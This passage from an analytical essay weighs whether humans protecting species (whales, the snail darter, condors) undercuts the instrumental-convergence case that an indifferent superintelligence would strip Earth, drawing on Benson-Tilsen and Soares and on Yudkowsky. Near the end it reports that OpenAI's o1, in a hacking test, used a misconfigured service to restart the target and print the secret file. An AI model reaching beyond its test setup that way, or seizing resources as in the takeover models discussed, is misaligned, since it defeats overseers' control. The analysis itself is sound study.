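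Tourism is harder to classify. Onofri and Nunes cite an estimate that whale watching brings in $2.1 billion a year, while the profit from killing a whale ranges from about $13,000 for a minke to $85,000 for a fin whale. A tour company could protect whales for the ticket money alone. But humanity as a whole can't sell tickets to anyone else, so the classification depends on why tourists want to see whales. If they care whether the whales are real and will still be there next year, then people who care about whales are paying for the protection. Tourists who would be just as happy with a good film want entertainment, and the whale is only a means to it.

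### Taking from a place one doesn't care about

The owner in these models wants money and has ordinary powers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, ask what an agent would do if it could plan perfectly and had any goal at all, as long as it was indifferent to some part of the world. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its resources determine which actions are open to it. Its success is the sum of how much it likes the final state of each region:

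U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in the sum is the same whatever happens there. A forest in such a region matters to the agent only for what it can supply to other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it uses up nothing permanently and at some point produces something new. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. A "free lunch" doesn't need to borrow any resources at the start.

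The first theorem shows only that if a cheap lunch is available in the forest and needs only resources the agent isn't using elsewhere, then at least one of the agent's best plans takes it. An equally good plan might leave the forest alone. The second theorem rules this out if the forest's yield would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with nothing from the forest. In that case, every best plan takes something from the forest.

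The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the forest. Let Δu be how much more the agent values the best possible state of the forest than the worst. If taking from the forest would gain the agent more than Δu elsewhere, it still takes. So if people could have taken something useful without lasting loss to themselves and didn't, they cared about the forest at least as much as about what they gave up. What people give up to protect a forest is therefore evidence of how much they care about it, as well as whether they do.

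The paper assumes indifference and works out the consequences. Its theorems don't depend on counting goals, so the objections to counting don't apply to them, although Thorstad lists the paper among the power-seeking theorems. The paper also avoids the difficulty that forests posed for Tarsney's result about resources. Felling a forest rules out futures in which it still stands, but an indifferent agent loses nothing by that.

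But an agent could satisfy the second theorem by collecting fallen branches once a year, without stripping the place bare. An agent does strip a region in a toy example, the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. It values ones more in some regions than in others. If it gives no weight to one region and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, every best plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one.

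The bits that the agent burns never grow back and are useful only as fuel, so it has no reason to wait. Trees and whales do grow back, which is why a patient owner in Colin Clark's model keeps some alive to harvest later. An indifferent agent is more likely to farm a species than to use it up if the species reproduces quickly and the agent has no better use for the space it occupies.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications. Their model treats regions as independent, though in reality smoke and rivers cross borders. It assumes the agent always finds the best plan, which no real agent can do, so it may be of little use in predicting what a limited agent would do. It also places the agent outside the world it acts on and includes other agents only as things whose behavior the agent can predict.

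In their model, the agent leaves a region alone if stripping it costs more than it yields. They doubt that this would protect Earth from a superintelligence. A square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules in its plants and animals, on average. They add that richer energy sources elsewhere wouldn't help, because the agent could use those as well. (How much an AI would lose by sparing Earth is a separate question.)

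By those figures, the living things on a patch of land store only about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it. An agent that could use sunlight efficiently would gain far more by collecting it on that land than by burning what grows there. That makes Swanson's problem worse than Colin Clark's for land animals, since an owner with no interest in hunting them might still want their habitat.

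An agent with limited equipment will start where the returns are best, so some of the remaining wilderness may be land that humans haven't gotten to yet.

### Cows and horses

Soares applies the same reasoning to domestic animals in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He answers the objection that humans don't kill all the cows by noting that the horse population fell dramatically after the automobile was invented. He argues that humans keep cows because they can't yet turn the same materials into anything more useful, and he expects cow numbers to fall too if lab-grown meat succeeds.

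Soares agrees with the objection that there are still a lot of horses because people like them. He says that if an AI cared about humans and enjoyed having them around, the way some people do with horses, it wouldn't kill them. He thinks such an AI would be very hard to make.

Horses are a useful case because their main economic use shrank while people went on liking them. The fall in their number roughly measures how many horses people had kept for work, and the number that remain roughly measures how much people like them. These measures are rough because some horses still work on ranches, and racing is a business. Many people also keep a horse because they enjoy riding, and they might switch to something else if it were more fun.

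The case also shows that an agent's reasons for sparing a species can stop applying, so an indifferent agent that would spare a species in 1900 might wipe it out in 2000. Every reason listed above, except having no use for the place, holds only while no substitute takes fewer resources, and better machines can make a useless place useful.

Somebody has to pay for a pet horse's hay and stable every year. A wild animal such as a whale feeds itself, and people who leave it alone give up only the profit from killing it. A pet horse is therefore fairly good evidence of affection, while a living whale is much weaker evidence.

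### Testing a protected species

To judge whether a protected species is evidence of concern, ask whether an indifferent agent in the protectors' position would have spared it anyway:

1. Would it pay to kill the animals, given how fast they breed, what the last ones cost to catch and what the money could earn elsewhere?
2. If not, is the land worth more without them, after the cost of clearing it?
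3. If either answer is yes, do the species' other uses make up the difference, and is there no cheaper way to get them?

If the indifferent agent would have taken the animals or their land and people didn't, then people gave something up to protect them, and something they care about must explain why. Likewise, if an indifferent owner would keep 45,000 animals and people keep 100,000, only the other 55,000 count as evidence.

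A patient owner who cared only about profit could also have wanted the whaling moratorium that began in 1986. If 300 blue whales were left, then with the earlier figures for growth and habitat, an owner with a discount rate of 2 percent would want 45,000 whales and would forbid all hunting until there were that many. That would take about 107 years by the growth formula. An owner with a discount rate of 5 percent and cheap enough boats would kill the last 300 now. So a ban on hunting a depleted species distinguishes people who care about the species from impatient owners, but not from patient ones. A ban would be clearer evidence if it continued after the whales had recovered, or if it covered a species still plentiful enough to hunt at a profit.

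Chimpanzees breed slowly and live in forest that people can often sell or farm, so an owner indifferent to nature would probably have cleared much of it. But a reserve on steep ground far from any road might have survived even under that owner. A reserve on good soil beside a growing town is much better evidence of concern for nature, especially if somebody has offered to buy the land.

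## Why humans protect species

People have left some land to wildlife that an owner who cared nothing for nature would have cleared. They may not have done so for the animals' sake. They might have been following a religious rule, trying to think well of themselves, or misjudging what the land was worth. Researchers have tried to identify people's motives by observing what they protect and asking what they would pay for conservation and what they believe.

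### The snail darter

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would cover 16,500 acres, much of it productive farmland, and the project would supply enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river. A few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardize an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. The Interior Department listed the fish as endangered in 1975. As far as anyone knew, it lived only in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood.

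In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the dam even though it was almost ready to operate and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost." He added that Congress considered the value of endangered species "incalculable" and that courts had no authority to weigh it against a sum of money.

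This looks like costly protection of a useless animal. Biologists knew of about 130 species of darter and were finding roughly one more each year, so losing one would have removed little of the world's genetic information.

But stopping the Tellico Dam may have cost very little. Most of the money already spent could not be recovered, however the Court ruled. When the project was about 80 percent complete, a lower court had found that TVA stood to lose $53 million of the $78 million it had spent by then. The cost of saving the fish was therefore the value of the finished dam, minus the cost of finishing it and the value of the farmland it would flood. After the ruling, Congress created a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions, and the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico. One member, the president's chief economist Charles Schultze, remarked that the dam was 95 percent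 complete and still not worth finishing. An agent indifferent to the fish might therefore have stopped the project too.

Many of the dam's opponents had wanted to save the river before anyone had heard of the fish. Local residents and conservation groups held up construction for 21 months with an injunction under a different environmental law, and Etnier discovered the snail darter a few months before it ended. The discovery gave them a new legal argument, and it is hard to tell how many of them cared about the fish itself.

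Tennessee's legislators then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*. TVA closed the gates in 1979. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and the government later reclassified it from endangered to threatened.

The Act itself is better evidence about motives than the fate of the dam. The House committee that reported the bill appealed mainly to self-interest, noting that researchers had found a chemical important in human ovulation in a common plant and asking what cancer cures unstudied plants might contain. An agent indifferent to the species themselves would weigh the cost of protecting them against the risk of losing something useful. But Congress deliberately left out a qualification in earlier laws, which had required agencies to protect species only where this was practicable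 and consistent with their main purposes.

Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson (2015), in *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom*, doubt that insurance can justify much protection. They argue that most rare species do little for people because they are rare, and that the small chance of one proving useful is almost certainly worth less than what people could gain from using its habitat. If that is right, members of Congress either overrated the insurance or also had other reasons for protecting species. They may also have used the argument from self-interest because they expected it to persuade their colleagues.

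It is unclear how many members of Congress foresaw a case like the snail darter when they passed the Endangered Species Act. When Representative John Dingell explained the bill to the House, his examples were whooping cranes and grizzly bears.

### Where the money goes

The California condor is a better test than the snail darter because people have paid to save it for decades. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild condors, leaving all 27 surviving birds in captivity. Zoos bred them and released the young, and there are now more than 500. By a common estimate, the rescue had cost more than $35 million by the late 2000s and was costing about $2 million a year.

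Saving the condor is hard to justify as a business decision. Condors eat carcasses, but so do ravens, coyotes and turkey vultures, and the 27 condors in captivity were not clearing any from the wild. Some visitors pay to see condors, but a company that wanted an attraction would be unlikely to choose a bird that usually lays one egg every two years. The rescue cost little, about 12 cents for each American over several decades.

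High Country News reported a survey in which Donald Coursey, of the University of Chicago, asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 endangered or threatened land animals. Respondents rated bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears highest, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels lowest. Federal spending on recovery was similarly biased, at nearly $5 million for each Florida panther and nearly $1.5 million for each condor.

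Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, used statistics to examine how two sets of traits influenced which species the US government protected and how much it spent on each. The scientific traits included how endangered a species was and how distinct it was from its relatives. The traits they called visceral included the animal's size and whether people thought of it as a higher form of life. The visceral traits had a much greater influence. Hance (2008), in *Public decides worth of endangered species based on looks first*, reports that a researcher who combined 60 studies of what people would pay to conserve particular species similarly found that how attractive people found the animal mattered most.

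The government would favor species with no close relatives, whatever they looked like, if it protected species for the information they contain, and those closest to extinction if it wanted every species to exist for its own sake. Neither account fits these findings well. The effect of size may come partly from cost, since large animals need more land, and partly from tourism. But Coursey's respondents ranked species similarly to the government, even though they weren't buying land.

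Fondness for eagles and bears explains more of the pattern. People could enjoy seeing or thinking about these animals, or they could want them to exist regardless of any enjoyment, and spending records can't distinguish between these motives.

### Paying for what one will never see

In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), the economist John Krutilla pointed out that many people get satisfaction from knowing that some wilderness remains, even though they would be appalled to find themselves in it. Because they don't pay to visit, market prices don't reflect what the wilderness is worth to them. Economists now call this existence value, the amount people would pay to keep a place or species in existence even if they never use or see it. They usually estimate it by asking people how much they would pay.

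The best-known attempt followed the wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989. The state hired Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and colleagues to estimate what the spill had cost Americans who would never visit the area. Interviewers described the damage to 1,043 people across the country, along with a plan to provide escort ships to prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They then asked whether each person would vote for the plan if it raised their household's taxes once by a randomly assigned amount. About two thirds said yes at $10, and about a third at $120. The median household was willing to pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion over some 91 million households.

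Leslie Richardson and John Loomis pooled 67 such estimates from 31 studies in *The Total Economic Value of Threatened, Endangered and Rare Species* (2009). On average, households said they would pay about $8 a year for the striped shiner, a small fish, and about $65 for the northern spotted owl. Existence value is only part of these estimates, because they also include the value of any use people make of the animals. Some respondents in the salmon studies, for example, presumably fish.

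In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), a study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and colleagues raised the most serious doubt about whether the amounts people say they would pay to protect animals show how much they value them. They asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating birds were landing and dying. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The amount per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

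People who valued each bird would have offered far more to save the larger number. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, in *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), argued that answers to such questions measure what people would pay for moral satisfaction. The economist James Andreoni had already called the pleasure people get from giving "warm glow". On this account, a person who offers $80 is paying to feel generous, so the number of birds saved makes little difference to the offer.

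Defenders of the surveys blamed the questionnaire, in which shoppers also read what share of the whole bird population the nets would save. The share was much less than 1 percent in one version, less than 1 percent in another and about 2 percent in the third, and a sensible reader might treat all three as "a few." Some other studies find that people offer more money when more animals would be saved. In Richardson and Loomis's statistical analysis, larger gains in an animal's numbers went with larger payments.

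The objection also affects some values more than others. Someone who only wants a species to exist is satisfied whether 50,000 or 250,000 of its members survive, so the amount she offers should barely change with the number. But concern for a species' existence doesn't explain the shoppers' offers of about $80, because the oil ponds didn't threaten any species with extinction.

People also tend to promise more than they pay. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues compared promised with actual payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35 to 1. Correcting for a bias of that size would not reduce a large existence value to zero. A panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which advised the US government after the spill, concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable starting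 point for assessing damages. The panel treated insensitivity to scale as a serious concern and recommended that surveys test for it.

The warm glow seems to depend on thinking that the birds' deaths are bad, since nobody feels generous for putting nets over ponds that birds never visit. A donor who wanted only the feeling would be as well off with a charity that lied about its results, but most donors would presumably be angry to discover the lie. The Atlanta figures are good evidence that concern for birds doesn't grow in proportion to their number, but much weaker evidence that the concern is absent.

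### What people say they believe

Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson tried to find out how many people believe that nature has intrinsic value. They examined 42 statements from earlier surveys and concluded that the wording of most could put people in the wrong group. For example, a person who values forests only for their usefulness can agree that their destruction makes her sad, and someone can agree that forests are good for the spirits while also valuing them for themselves.

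*Does nature have value beyond what it provides humans?*, an article in The Conversation, reports a survey of more than 2,700 households in Ohio. More than 82 percent of Ohioans agreed that wildlife has inherent value beyond its utility to people, as did 81 percent of a national sample. The proportion was high among both hunters and non-hunters.

People can agree with a statement without acting on it, and in Ohio those who held the belief behaved only slightly differently from those who didn't. Vucetich and colleagues measured the link between the belief and various kinds of outdoor recreation with a coefficient that is 0 when two yes-or-no answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, and every value was below 0.17. They also asked whether it was acceptable to leave a bear alone in three situations. Believers' answers differed slightly from other people's if the bear had wandered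 near homes or raided a garbage can. If it had broken into houses, the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers don't see this as a problem, because on their account intrinsic value means that anyone who wants to kill a bear needs a good reason, and a broken front door may be one. They also define intrinsic value as deserving respect for what a thing is, which differs slightly from terminal value. Someone may think a beetle deserves respect without wanting to do anything for it. So the share of people who want wild species to exist for their own sake strongly enough to pay for them is at most 82 percent, and probably well below that.

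Later studies have tried to separate the belief more clearly from human benefits. In *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings*, Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022) presented a representative sample of 1,508 people in Singapore with a thought experiment about the last human on Earth. Because no one would be left to benefit from nature, any remaining duty to it couldn't rest on future human use. The best predictor of a felt duty to conserve nature was the belief that sentient beings, those able to feel, have value in themselves.

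That result helps animals more than species, because a species can't feel anything and most endangered plants presumably can't either. But *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* (2023) describes experiments in which people also attributed intrinsic value to some things without minds, and therefore thought it more wrong to harm them. Participants associated this value with traits such as beauty, rarity, age and sacredness. Rarity makes a species less useful, as Vucetich and colleagues argue, but apparently makes it seem more valuable in itself.

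High figures for intrinsic values can also depend on how researchers classify the answers. In a survey of 572 people in Finland's Archipelago Sea, *Balancing landscape values and tourism choices* (2025), between 73 and 80 percent of each group of respondents described intrinsic values in their own words. But the researchers counted praise for beautiful scenery as intrinsic, so these figures could include tourists who value the area because they enjoy the view.

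Some evidence suggests that these beliefs influence behavior. *An examination of how six reasons for valuing nature are endorsed* (2023), a study across 12 countries, cites earlier research in which intrinsic reasons predicted environmentally friendly behavior better than instrumental ones. It also notes that economic, health and well-being reasons are associated with such behavior. These findings don't necessarily contradict the Ohio results, which concerned recreation and the treatment of bears.

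### Relational values

Some reasons for protecting nature fit badly under either "useful" or "valuable in itself." The Yurok Tribe of northern California, which began releasing condors on its ancestral land in 2022, treats the condor as sacred and uses its feathers in ceremonies. Another bird with the same feathers wouldn't be a substitute, so the tribe doesn't value the condor only as a means to an end. But the tribe's reasons also come from its own history with the condor, so a stranger wouldn't have them.

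In *Why protect nature?* (2016), Chan, Balvanera and colleagues proposed a third category for such cases, relational values, which people find in their relationships with nature and in keeping those relationships as they should be. *Exploring the Construct of Relational Values* (2020) includes among them beliefs about the right way to treat nature and a sense of responsibility toward it. Other writers list identity, place, heritage, care and stewardship. *Toward a relational biodiversity economics* (2025) adds that people give time and money to conservation without any clear benefit to themselves, and that standard cost-benefit analysis tends to miss their motives.

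Himes and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Why nature matters* and found that the meanings of intrinsic, instrumental and relational value overlap. Some papers even discuss benefits that involve no use, such as existence value, as instrumental value because they satisfy human preferences. By that definition, everything people want has instrumental value, so no evidence about conservation could show that people protect species for any other reason.

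It is more helpful to ask whether the valued thing could be replaced. Vucetich and colleagues say that a hammer is replaceable when its owner values it only for driving nails. If it belonged to her grandparents, she has a reason to look after that particular hammer, though nobody else does. Relational values resemble the second case. In the terms used here, the owner terminally values her connection with the hammer, rather than the hammer by itself.

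Such connections can explain choices that are puzzling under both earlier accounts. The bald eagle, for example, is near the top of Coursey's list and is the national emblem of the United States. Relational values would also explain why people care intensely about one river and hardly at all about a similar one abroad. But they are only a partial explanation. In the Singapore result, the sense of duty is tied most closely to sentient beings themselves, and many of the people who would pay to protect owls have no history with them.

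### What the world spends

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) tracks spending on nature-based solutions, which include protecting, restoring and sustainably managing ecosystems. *State of Finance for Nature 2026* reports that this spending totaled $220 billion in 2023, the latest year with consistent data. That is about 0.2 percent of world output, based on UNEP's figure of $571 billion for 0.5 percent.

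| What the money was for | Billions of dollars, 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity and landscape protection (public) | 82.2 | 37% |
| Sustainable farming, forestry and fishing (public) | 66.3 | 30% |
| Pollution abatement (public) | 15.1 | 7% |
| Wastewater management (public) | 15.0 | 7% |
| Environmental policy and other (public) | 11.6 | 5% |
| International development finance | 6.8 | 3% |
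| Private finance | 23.4 | 11% |

People do most of this spending for their own benefit. Farming, forestry, fishing, pollution control and wastewater make up 44 percent of it and obviously benefit people. A nature-based solution must by definition benefit both people and biodiversity, so no line in the table is spending purely for nature's sake. The largest private item, at about $7 billion, is offsets, which compensate for damage from development projects. The philanthropy that UNEP tracks comes to less than $1 billion.

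The line for biodiversity and landscape protection, about 0.07 percent of world output, is the most likely to contain money spent for the sake of other species. That figure is probably well above what this part of public budgets spends for their sake, because landscapes include parks where people walk and hills that keep rivers clean. It is also approximate, since UNEP estimates it by applying fixed shares to government budget lines. UNEP counts $7.3 trillion of finance in 2023 for activities that directly harm nature, over 30 times the spending on nature-based solutions.

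Conservation budgets leave out the value of the crops and timber that protected land could have produced, which in some places will far exceed the rangers' wages. But *High and Far* (2009), a study of protected areas in 147 countries by Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff, found that they tend to lie on higher, steeper and more remote land than randomly selected areas would. Much of it is land that an owner indifferent to other species might not have cleared anyway.

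These sums are hard to reconcile with the survey answers. If every American household paid $65 a year for the spotted owl, the owl would receive about $7.5 billion a year. Payments for eleven equally popular species would match what governments worldwide spend domestically on biodiversity and landscapes. Some of the gap must come from exaggerated answers, and some may come from the difficulty of collecting money from millions of people who would each pay a little if the others did.

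### The part that use doesn't explain

Conservation is hard to explain instrumentally when people pay year after year to protect rare animals that provide them no practical service, such as the condor. Insurance against a future need for the species can't account for the spending, since freezing tissue would be far cheaper. Tourism might pay for some of it, but many people say they would pay to protect animals they never expect to see.

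It seems nearly certain that humans have some concern of this kind. Otherwise, condor breeders, donors, survey respondents and legislators must all have miscalculated their own interests in the same direction. The strength of this concern is much less clear. Public spending that could reflect it is well under a tenth of one percent of world output, and goes disproportionately to animals that people find attractive. There is even less evidence that people will accept large losses to protect a species. Abandoning the Tellico Dam would probably have caused only a small loss, but Congress still had it finished.

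It is also uncertain whether people want the species to exist, want to keep a relationship with it, or want to feel that they have helped. An indifferent agent has none of these motives, so any of them sets humans apart from it. Which motive people have matters more for predicting how much protection they will provide, since someone who mainly wants to feel that she has helped may stop after the first $80.

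## Whether it matters that humans are not consistent maximizers

Defenders of instrumental convergence can respond to the example of chimpanzee reserves without explaining why people created them. They can argue that the thesis is about coherent agents, whose preferences are consistent enough that we can describe them as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. Humans contradict themselves and miss chances to get what they want, so on this view, how they treat forests doesn't test the thesis.

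### What coherence requires

Suppose a landowner prefers a forest to a farm, a farm to a golf course, and a golf course to a forest. She owns a forest. She pays a dealer $1,000 to swap it for a golf course, another $1,000 to swap the golf course for a farm, and another $1,000 to swap the farm for her old forest. She now owns the same forest but is $3,000 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades with her.

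In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences never run in circles, and which meet a few other conditions of consistency, acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. It behaves as if it had given every outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and always chose the act a with the highest value of

EU(a) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ)

where each p is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a.

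The formula doesn't determine what the agent values. A second landowner might value the chimpanzees in her forest at $500,000. She would turn down $300,000 for the land and accept $600,000. If a new road brought a 10 percent chance of losing the chimpanzees, she would allow it for any payment above $50,000. No dealer could lead her through a series of trades that left her where she started but with less money, and she would spare the chimpanzees unless someone offered her a very high price.

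Human incoherence and the value people place on nature are rival explanations for why people leave a forest standing. Yudkowsky and Soares use the second when they call the human fondness for nature contingent, and it would work just as well if humans were perfectly coherent. Anyone who relies on incoherence has to claim that people would have cleared the forest if they had reasoned consistently.

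Inconsistency alone doesn't predict that people will spare other species, because an inconsistent owner might just as easily clear a forest she would rather have kept. Shoppers in Atlanta offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. A shopper who always answered this way would pay $8,000 for nets over 100 ponds, each saving 2,000 birds, if the nets were sold one pond at a time, but only $88 if they were sold together. Her inconsistency could give the birds too much protection or too little, depending on how the nets were sold. Inconsistency would explain why people spare species only if their mistakes tended toward leaving things alone.

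### Three reasons to leave a forest standing

Setting aside forests that would cost too much to clear, people might leave one standing because:

- they value the species that live there;
- their wants are soon satisfied, so they have enough timber and farmland and would gain almost nothing from more;
- they fail to act on their wants, because they are lazy or disorganized or haven't noticed what the land is worth.

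Failing to act on a goal is a defect, but having a limited goal is not, since an agent can want 100 tons of timber and have no use for the 101st without contradicting itself.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens as people become richer and more capable.

| Why people spare species | As they grow richer | As they grow more capable |
|---|---|---|
| They value them | They pay more to protect them | They protect them more effectively |
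| Their wants are soon satisfied | They stop clearing land, but don't pay to protect it | They still have no reason to clear more |
| They fail to act on their wants | They spare species only as long as they stay disorganized | They clear what they had overlooked |

People have paid for decades of captive breeding to save the California condor, which is hard to explain unless they value the bird. Someone who has enough land, or is too lazy to drain a marsh, may leave the birds there alone, but neither reason would lead them to pay for a breeding program. People may leave a forest in a remote valley uncleared because they value it, because they have enough land, or because they are too lazy to clear it.

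### What people offer as they grow richer

The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage by which the amount people say they would pay rises when their income rises by 1 percent. If it is above 1, richer people offer a larger share of their income. If it is between 0 and 1, they offer more money but a smaller share.

Jacobsen and Hanley (2008), in *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, pooled 145 estimates from 46 surveys on six continents. They left out surveys that covered only people's use of a place or questioned only its visitors, so existence value plays a large part in the answers. They estimated that willingness to pay had an income elasticity of 0.38, whether they used respondents' incomes or GDP per person. At that elasticity, a household that would pay $50 on an income of $20,000 would pay about $120 on an income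 of $200,000, and the share of its income would fall from 0.25 percent to 0.06 percent.

The estimate is shaky, because income had no statistically significant effect once Jacobsen and Hanley allowed for continent, habitat, the type of question and other features of each survey. When they kept only the two features that mattered, income was significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95. When they published the study in a journal in 2009, they noted the large variation but kept their conclusion that demand for conservation rises with a nation's wealth and that the elasticity is below 1.

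Later work supports this. In *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay, relative price changes and public natural capital values* (2023), Moritz Drupp and colleagues used almost 400 studies to estimate an elasticity of about 0.8. Their figure covers ecosystem benefits in general, including many that people use, so it may overstate how quickly concern for unseen species grows with income.

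In surveys, people with higher incomes offer more to protect species, as we would expect if people value species. But their offers seem to grow more slowly than their incomes, which casts some doubt on the idea that people's wants are soon satisfied. If they were, the rich would have little else to spend money on, and their offers should grow faster than their incomes. The slower growth suggests that their other wants keep growing too. However, each survey asked about a fixed program, and a rich household might support more programs than a poor one, so the surveys may understate how fast total support for species grows with income.

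Surveys record what people want, not what they do, so they are weak evidence about whether people fail to act on their wants. Comparing countries helps more. Jacobsen and Hanley describe McPherson and Nieswiadomy's 2005 study of threatened birds and mammals in 113 countries, which found signs that wildlife declines as incomes begin to rise and recovers at higher incomes. If wildlife had survived only because people were too incompetent to destroy it, the richest and best-organized countries should be wiping it out. But rich countries can also import timber and beef from poorer ones, and some have already lost their most vulnerable species, so the pattern doesn't prove that wealth makes people gentler toward wildlife.

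### Easygoing people and an ambitious species

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that human restraint is misleading for a different reason. He did so in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He was answering people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Most of the piece concerns how little sunlight Earth needs and why an AI might still refuse to leave that much. He also asks why anyone should expect a superintelligence to keep taking more, when many people stop working once they have a million dollars.

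He answers that humanity as a whole is not easygoing, even though individuals can be. Plenty of people won't stoop for a $20 bill in the street, but if a billion dollars is free, somebody will try to take it. Many peasants were no doubt happy in their huts, but over the centuries the species still spread over more land, made stronger metals and worked out why the stars burn.

This argument weakens the evidence from conservation less than it seems to. Humanity as a whole also created reserves and whaling bans, through treaties, votes and inspectors. If humanity is an agent that never lets up, then such an agent has protected chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's example does show that it is easier for a crowd to take something than to spare it. One ambitious person can open a mine, but a forest survives only if everyone leaves it alone. That makes it difficult to infer what most people want from what the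 crowd has taken.

Yudkowsky also points out that nobody has offered the easygoing friend a magic button that would let him take over the world. We can't infer that an agent doesn't want something if it has never had the chance to take it. This is a fair point about the friend, but it applies less well to chimpanzees, because humans already have nearly absolute power over them and have had plenty of time to use it. Still, the remaining chimpanzee forest is worth very little compared with the world economy, so sparing it is weak evidence of what people would do if sparing something cost them a tenth of their income.

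### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficer would accept any plan whose expected utility is at least some threshold, T. That could include a plan to build a maximizer with the same goal and let it do the work. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky compares this to a very lazy person for whom making tireless genies might be the laziest option.

The argument shows that a satisficer could build a maximizer, but doesn't show that it would. The satisficer would be equally content with any other plan that scores above T, including doing the work itself. Building a maximizer would also be risky. Human developers have trouble giving an AI exactly the goals they intend, and an agent with the same trouble could lose a result it already considers good enough.

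An agent can want very little and still have a use for more resources. If it wants only a cabin, but wants to be as certain as possible of keeping it, it can always use another guard or a second cabin. The gains soon become tiny, so even a slight concern for the forest next door would outweigh them. An agent indifferent to the forest would keep collecting guards as long as each one helped at all.

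Yudkowsky's more practical argument is that companies wouldn't stop at an easygoing AI, because it would be less profitable. He thinks training AI on harder and harder problems will teach it to be persistent, and his example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a hacking test, the software that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network and found a misconfigured service that controlled the test's software. It then started a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the secret file.

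That seems likely, but o1's goal was a single file. Persistence makes an agent better at getting what it wants, whether it wants one file or the whole planet. Yudkowsky argues separately that an AI would want more. He expects uncontrolled training to produce a utility function with perhaps a hundred parts, at least one of which the AI could always satisfy a little better with more energy. People may well have a part like that too, but in the case of chimpanzees, another part sometimes outweighs it.

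### Whether AI systems approach the ideal

If instrumental convergence applies only to coherent agents, its defenders need to show that AI systems will be coherent, or close to it. They usually argue that an AI that went in circles like the landowner would waste effort, so training that rewards results should make it more consistent.

An agent would make its preferences consistent only up to a point. Fixing an inconsistency that nobody will ever exploit has no benefit, and checking all of its preferences against each other takes computing power that the agent could use for something else. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent from lies or threats, which people use to exploit each other far more often than they use circular trades.

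Some successful organizations are incoherent too. Suppose a council has three members, each with consistent preferences. One ranks forest above farm above golf course, another ranks farm above golf course above forest, and the third ranks golf course above forest above farm. By two votes to one, the council prefers forest to farm, farm to golf course, and golf course to forest, as the landowner does. Company boards that vote by majority can have the same problem, and many companies with such boards do very well.

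*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured coherence in language models by giving them many pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better, and the largest models' preferences were circular less than 1 percent of the time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test using outcomes from the same collection. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, by changing the one feature that made it worth choosing, and had models compare each version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers the fourth version to some statement, it should be at least as likely to prefer the fifth. On average, the likelihood of preferring the outcome to a given statement rose or stayed level across all seven versions in only 59.5 percent of cases, although the models picked the better of two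 versions about 97 percent of the time when they saw them side by side.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 scored 59 percent when it had time to reason and 41 percent when it didn't, and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher both times. Time to reason raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The models that reasoned were most consistent about outcomes in a category called life and species, at 89 percent, and least consistent about personal freedom, at 39 percent. These scores measure how consistent the models' choices were, not how highly they value species.

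The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, but the test is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. It is also lenient in one way, because a model that ignores the differences between versions produces a flat line and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 percent, and its average line was nearly flat.

AI systems could become more coherent for reasons other than scale. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), developers increasingly train for coherence directly, and systems that work alongside other AIs have to be predictable enough for the others to plan around them. Future systems will probably be more consistent than current ones, though perhaps only in the situations their training covers.

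### What coherence would tell us

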